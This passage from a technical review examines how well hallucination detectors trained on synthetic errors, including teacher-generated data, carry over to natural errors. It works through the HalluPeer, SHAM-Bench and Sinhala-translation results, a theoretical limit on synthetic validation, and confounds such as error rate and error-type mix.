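| ANLI examples and synthetic data | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Tuning the cut-off removes more than half of the benefit of the synthetic data, so much of that benefit came from moving scores to the right side of 0.5. This helps developers who have no labelled examples of natural errors, but those who have some could get much of the same benefit by tuning the cut-off.

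Further training on the synthetic items alone also improved AlignScore, from 70.4% to 72.7% with a fixed cut-off and from 72.2% to 73.7% with a tuned one.

The scores on individual datasets are some evidence that the detector did not simply copy GPT-4's judgement, since a copy should be good and bad at the same things. The detector scored higher than GPT-4 on sentences from AI search engines (74.6% against 67.6%) and lower on claims from Wikipedia (72.2% against 80.4%). Both did badly on answers to experts' questions, at about 59%, but so did every other system. The two could still share many individual mistakes.

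The experiment doesn't include a detector trained on the same amount of human-labelled data or data from another teacher model. It therefore shows that GPT-4's data was useful, but not whether data less influenced by GPT-4 would have been more useful.

The comparison with GPT-4 also dates from 2024. In 2026, *SHAM-Bench* compared a newer MiniCheck detector, with 7 billion parameters, with a prompted GPT-5-mini on six tasks. In finding sentences with errors, MiniCheck had an average F1 score of 0.632 and GPT-5-mini 0.691. MiniCheck was slightly ahead on summaries (0.737 against 0.726) but far behind on text that models had written from structured data (0.492 against 0.635). SHAM-Bench was created partly because labels for whole sentences or claims, like those in LLM-AggreFact, are too coarse to test whether a detector can find the unsupported words.

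### Real mistakes in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* makes it possible to compare one detector on synthetic and natural errors in the same kind of text, which is rare. Two experts, who had not yet seen any detector's output, checked 1,161 real reviews of NeurIPS 2024 submissions against the papers and found genuine errors in 20 of the reviews. The researchers then ran several detectors on the reviews, including two they had trained only on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into reviews for another conference, ICLR.

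The counts are of whole reviews, 20 with an error and 1,141 without:

| Detector | Reviews flagged | Flagged reviews with a real error | Precision | Reviews with an error missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on synthetic errors | 272 | 20 | 7.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 356 | 19 | 5.3% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on synthetic errors | 280 | 16 | 5.7% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 402 | 14 | 3.5% | 6 |
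| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 396 | 20 | 5.1% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 20 | 17 | 85.0% | 3 |

The larger trained detector caught every review with an error, but it also flagged 252 of the 1,141 others, a false-positive rate of 22.1%. About thirteen of every fourteen reviews it flagged had no error. It might still be useful for screening, since a person would read 272 reviews instead of 1,161.

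A flagged review counts as a caught error even if the detector objected to a correct sentence, so these counts may overstate how many errors the detectors found. The sample is also small. A detector that catches all 20 errors could have a true catch rate as low as 83%, and the untrained model caught only one fewer.

A separate check gave a similar precision. The researchers ran their detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and inspected 200 consecutive flagged cases, of which 11 (5.5%) were genuine errors. In one, a reviewer asked why the paper under review used a threshold of 0.5, when the paper gives it as 0.2.

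Most of the low precision comes from the rarity of errors. If a share *π* of the reviews contain an error, and the detector flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the rest, its precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

On synthetic errors in NeurIPS reviews, the same kind of detector, also trained on the ICLR data, had 0.85 recall and 0.87 precision. About half of those test reviews contained an error, so its false-alarm rate *f* was about 0.13. With the same *r* and *f* but only 20 errors in 1,161 reviews, precision would have been about 10%. The lower proportion of reviews with errors therefore accounts for nearly all of the fall in precision from 87% to 7%, and the rise in the false-alarm rate from about 13% to 22% accounts for the rest.

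That rise has several possible causes. The researchers noticed that the detector flagged reviewers for repeating exaggerated claims from the papers. They also built the synthetic data only from reviews that agreed with the final assessment of the paper, so the detector saw few unusual ones in training. And if it had learned to recognise machine editing, it would flag correct reviews that somebody had polished with a chatbot. Nobody has checked how many of the 252 had been edited this way.

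Training raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the synthetic NeurIPS reviews by 23 points, from 63% to 86%, but raised its balanced accuracy on the real ones by only 6 points, from 83% to 89%. Much of what the model learned from the synthetic errors seems to have helped it detect only synthetic errors.

We would expect this if the detector had partly learned to spot the teacher's edits. But the real errors were apparently easier for the untrained model, which left less room for improvement. There were also so few real errors that the result on a single review changes balanced accuracy by 2.5 points. The two evaluations may also have used somewhat different prompts.

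Without any training on the task, Claude Opus 4.7 missed three of the errors but raised only three false alarms. For a conference that can afford to run a model like this on every review, the trained detector offers little beyond slightly higher recall.

### Detectors that expect the error rate they trained on

The HalluPeer detector learned from data with far more errors than real reviews contain. *SHAM-Bench* suggests that this kind of mismatch is a general problem for trained detectors. The benchmark combines 6,461 model outputs from six datasets in which people had marked the hallucinated words. The share of hallucinated words ranges from 3% in one set of summaries to 47% in another.

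The table compares a small detector trained on PsiloQA, a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth's human labels, and a prompted GPT-5-mini. The scores are F1 for marking the right words:

| Test set | Hallucinated words | PsiloQA detector | RAGTruth detector | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries | 3.0% | 0.053 | 0.835 | 0.541 |
| RAGTruth answers | 4.1% | 0.072 | 0.865 | 0.603 |
| FAVA-Bench answers | 14.2% | 0.210 | 0.327 | 0.260 |
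| FaithBench summaries | 15.4% | 0.225 | 0.323 | 0.387 |
| Mu-SHROOM answers | 32.6% | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.642 |
| Older summaries (Zhou and colleagues) | 46.6% | 0.547 | 0.357 | 0.514 |

The PsiloQA detector's score rises almost steadily with the share of hallucinated words. Hallucinations appear in 96% of its training examples, and it marks something in nearly every response. The RAGTruth detector, by contrast, marks too little in datasets where hallucinated words are common. Its training summaries contain few of them.

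The scoring exaggerates the contrast. A response without errors scores 1 if the detector marks nothing in it and 0 if it marks even one word. A detector that marks something in every response therefore gets no credit for the clean ones, while one that never marks anything gets full credit for them. Some of the RAGTruth detector's success on its own datasets may come from marking little, which happens to suit those datasets.

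The log-odds model gives a rough idea of how far off such a detector can be. With errors in 96% of its training examples, the PsiloQA detector starts from odds of 24 to 1 that a response contains an error. If only one in five responses contains an error when the detector is used, the correct starting odds are 1 to 4, so the detector's odds are 96 times too high. The real detector judges single words and doesn't apply one starting probability to a whole response, so its bias may not be that large.

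None of this is specific to synthetic data or to teachers. People labelled RAGTruth, and the detector trained on it still follows the error rate in its training data. PsiloQA's high error rate probably comes mainly from its designers' decision to withhold the passages.

Moving the cut-off can correct for a wrong error rate, but this takes more labelled data when errors are rare. A random sample of 300 NeurIPS reviews would contain only about five with an error, too few to choose a cut-off reliably.

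According to *SHAM-Bench*, balancing the two classes in the training data isn't enough. The paper recommends including enough examples of rare errors while keeping, or explicitly modelling, the error rate that the detector will meet in use. Those aims conflict if rare errors have to be over-represented, in which case the developer would have to correct the detector's scores afterwards.

### When the only test is synthetic

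Many developers have no labelled natural errors, so they validate their detectors on synthetic examples held out of training. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) did this in *Fact over Fiction* with a detector for Sinhala-to-English translations, for which no labelled hallucinations existed. Their synthetic errors include swapped names, changed numbers, antonyms and sentences that a translation model had re-encoded with a lot of randomness.

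The detector had a word-level F1 of 0.841 on held-out synthetic errors. The researchers also tested whether it used the Sinhala source sentence, a check that few other detectors have been given. When they removed the sentence or replaced it with another, the detector's ROC-AUC for ranking translations fell from 0.970 to about chance, which shows that it does use the source. However, a separate version that was never given a source still reached 0.850 from clues in the English alone.

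They then ran the detector on 1,485 translations from each of eight real systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 per system. Without human labels, nobody knows how many of these were errors. As a rough comparison, the detector flagged 4.5% of correct reference translations in the synthetic test. At that rate, false alarms alone would produce about 67 flags per system, so all 51 flags for the system with the fewest could be false.

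Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn that thresholds tuned on balanced synthetic data flag too much real output. They also found that the detector flags harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said". Their labelling method had labelled such synonyms as hallucinations in some of the training data. The synthetic test data contains the same error, so a detector that learned it would score higher on that data than one that didn't.

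*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why more synthetic test data wouldn't solve the problem. The result applies to a classifier that is trained and validated on synthetic inputs and then used on real ones. It assumes that a given input has the same chance of each label whether it is synthetic or real.

Suppose that a share *u* of the real inputs lies in a region where the generator never produces anything. Take a perfect classifier and reverse its answers in that region only. Its errors are now

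$$\text{synthetic error}=0,\qquad\text{real error}=u$$

The original and altered classifiers score identically on any amount of synthetic data, so no synthetic test can tell them apart. If the generator produces none of the real inputs, *u* is 1 and the altered classifier is always wrong on them. Odunlami and colleagues prove a more general version that only requires the model to be flexible enough to approximate the altered classifier. It holds even when the synthetic inputs are extremely close to the real ones by a standard measure of distance, so making a teacher's text more like human text doesn't guarantee a reliable synthetic test.

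They tested the idea on images. Four image generators recreated photographs of eight kinds of bear and big cat from captions, producing 32,200 synthetic pictures. The researchers then deliberately trained a bad classifier by labelling the synthetic pictures correctly and the real photographs incorrectly. It misclassified at most 0.5% of the synthetic pictures and 99.25% of the real ones.

The researchers point out that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce that classifier. When they trained 90 network designs normally, on synthetic pictures alone, the designs with lower error on synthetic pictures usually had lower error on real ones too. For pictures from one generator, error on the synthetic pictures accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real ones (r² = 0.92).

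So a synthetic test may be a reasonable way to choose between network designs. The comparison doesn't show whether it also works for choosing between training recipes, because every design learned from the same pictures. If only one recipe leaves a clue to the label in its data, a detector trained on that data can score higher than its rival on its own held-out examples but lower in use.

The theory also guarantees that good performance on synthetic inputs carries over to nearby real ones, provided that neither the classifier nor the true label changes abruptly between similar inputs. That condition fits factuality checking badly, because changing one digit can turn a supported claim into an unsupported one. Good performance on a synthetic example may therefore provide little assurance about a similar real claim.

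### Other reasons for a gap

The teacher model may be the reason a detector scores well on synthetic errors and badly on natural ones, but at least three other differences between the two datasets can produce the same result.

The domain often changes between training and testing too. A detector trained on news may do badly on medical answers, no matter who wrote its training data. *SHAM-Bench* includes two detectors trained on human-labelled RAGTruth data, and both generally did worse on other datasets. Testing on natural errors from the same kind of source as the training data, as in the HalluPeer test, avoids this problem.

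A test set's error rate affects precision and F1 even if the detector treats each claim the same way. Recall, the false-positive rate and ROC-AUC don't depend on the error rate, so they are better for comparing synthetic and natural test sets. Users will still notice precision at the natural error rate.

The *mix of error types* can change the score just as much. Suppose a detector catches 90% of invented entities and 50% of everything else. It would catch 77% of the errors in FADE's mix, where 67.5% are invented entities, but 52% in the real system's mix, where 5% are. Its recall would fall by 25 points even though it detects each type as well as before. A researcher can test this explanation by measuring recall for each type on synthetic errors, then averaging the results weighted by the natural proportions. If the average matches the score on natural errors, the mix accounts for the gap.

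Whether to call that teacher bias depends on who chose the types of error. If GPT-4 could write any type of error and kept inventing entities, the detector has inherited that tendency from GPT-4. If a developer's prompt asked for invented entities, the mix came from the prompt, and another teacher would probably have produced a similar one.

Human labels contain errors too. The prompted GPT-5-mini missed 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that people had marked in *SHAM-Bench*. GPT-5.4 sorted these misses and attributed 64% of them to annotator mistakes. Nobody checked its judgments by hand, and it may be biased towards agreeing with a smaller model from the same company. But if even half of those attributions are right, about 8% of all the marked passages are labelling errors, and a detector loses points for judging them correctly.

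Training two detectors on data that differs only in the teacher, then testing both on the same natural errors, would rule out these explanations, because the domain, the error rate and any wrong labels in the test would be the same for both. Adding a third detector, trained on an equal number of human-labelled errors from the same sources, would show how much performance is lost by using either teacher's data instead.
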